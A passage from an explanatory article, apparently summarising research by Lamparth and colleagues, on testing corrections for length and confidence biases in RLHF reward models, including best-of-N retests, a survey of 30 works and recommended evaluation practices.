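| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Rewarding length also encourages whatever accompanies length in the policy's answers. Removing that reward therefore improves quality if the policy's long answers tend to be worse, and reduces it if they tend to be better. The test set is identical in all four cases, so the test scores are also identical.

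The table also shows that substitution is defined more broadly than the name suggests. It includes any change in another surface feature, even one that a developer might welcome, such as less overconfidence. In the case of harmful substitution, for example, confidence falls, so no pressure has moved onto it.

The theorem shows that a fixed test set can mislead, but not how often it does. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N sampling results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. A good score on a fixed set is therefore some evidence of a good reward model, but not enough to show that a particular correction worked.

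### Testing corrections by using them

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length, using five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. One correction, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve that predicts reward from length across all prompts, then subtracts the predicted reward. On general questions, this cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. This can happen if prompts that need long answers also tend to have high-scoring answers. The correction then lowers the score of every long answer, even on a prompt where length had brought no advantage.

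The chosen answers got worse for two reward models, improved for two and didn't clearly change for the fifth, though all the differences were under two percentage points. Deleting a length probe, the method from *One Bias After Another*, did better, improving the results for four of the five. Lamparth and Fein developed that method and co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

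Their survey covers 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reports enough evidence to establish success as they define it. In five, the correction made answers worse in at least one setting, though in two of those the harm appeared only in the retest. Twelve reported better answers after training but didn't check enough other surface features, and thirteen didn't isolate or measure the effect on quality. None measured the trained policy's confidence, which the length penalty seems to have affected.

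A correction can work without meeting this standard. In one of the twelve works, by Shen and colleagues, human judges preferred the corrected policy's answers about 57% of the time, which is decent evidence of an improvement, whatever happened to the other features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a good test can only rule out substitution among the features it includes, because nobody can measure every feature.

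They recommend running best-of-N sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning with each of the two reward models, original and corrected, and comparing the resulting answers. Developers should measure the answers' true quality and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. Any judge of quality should be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same criteria would make the same mistakes. The test should also include at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

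Developers should also report how much the correction changes the spread of the rewards. If the correction halves every gap between rewards and κ stays at 1, a confident answer that led by 1.2 points now leads by 0.6, which multiplies its odds by 1.8 instead of 3.3. The policy would then become less confident even if the correction did nothing specific to confidence.

If quality falls after the correction, the researchers suggest trying weaker versions of it. For example, a developer might stop rewarding confidence and find that the policy's answers about drug interactions have become less accurate. If removing half the reward for confidence gives better answers than removing none, the original correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, confidence was probably a useful signal to the reward model of which answers were right.
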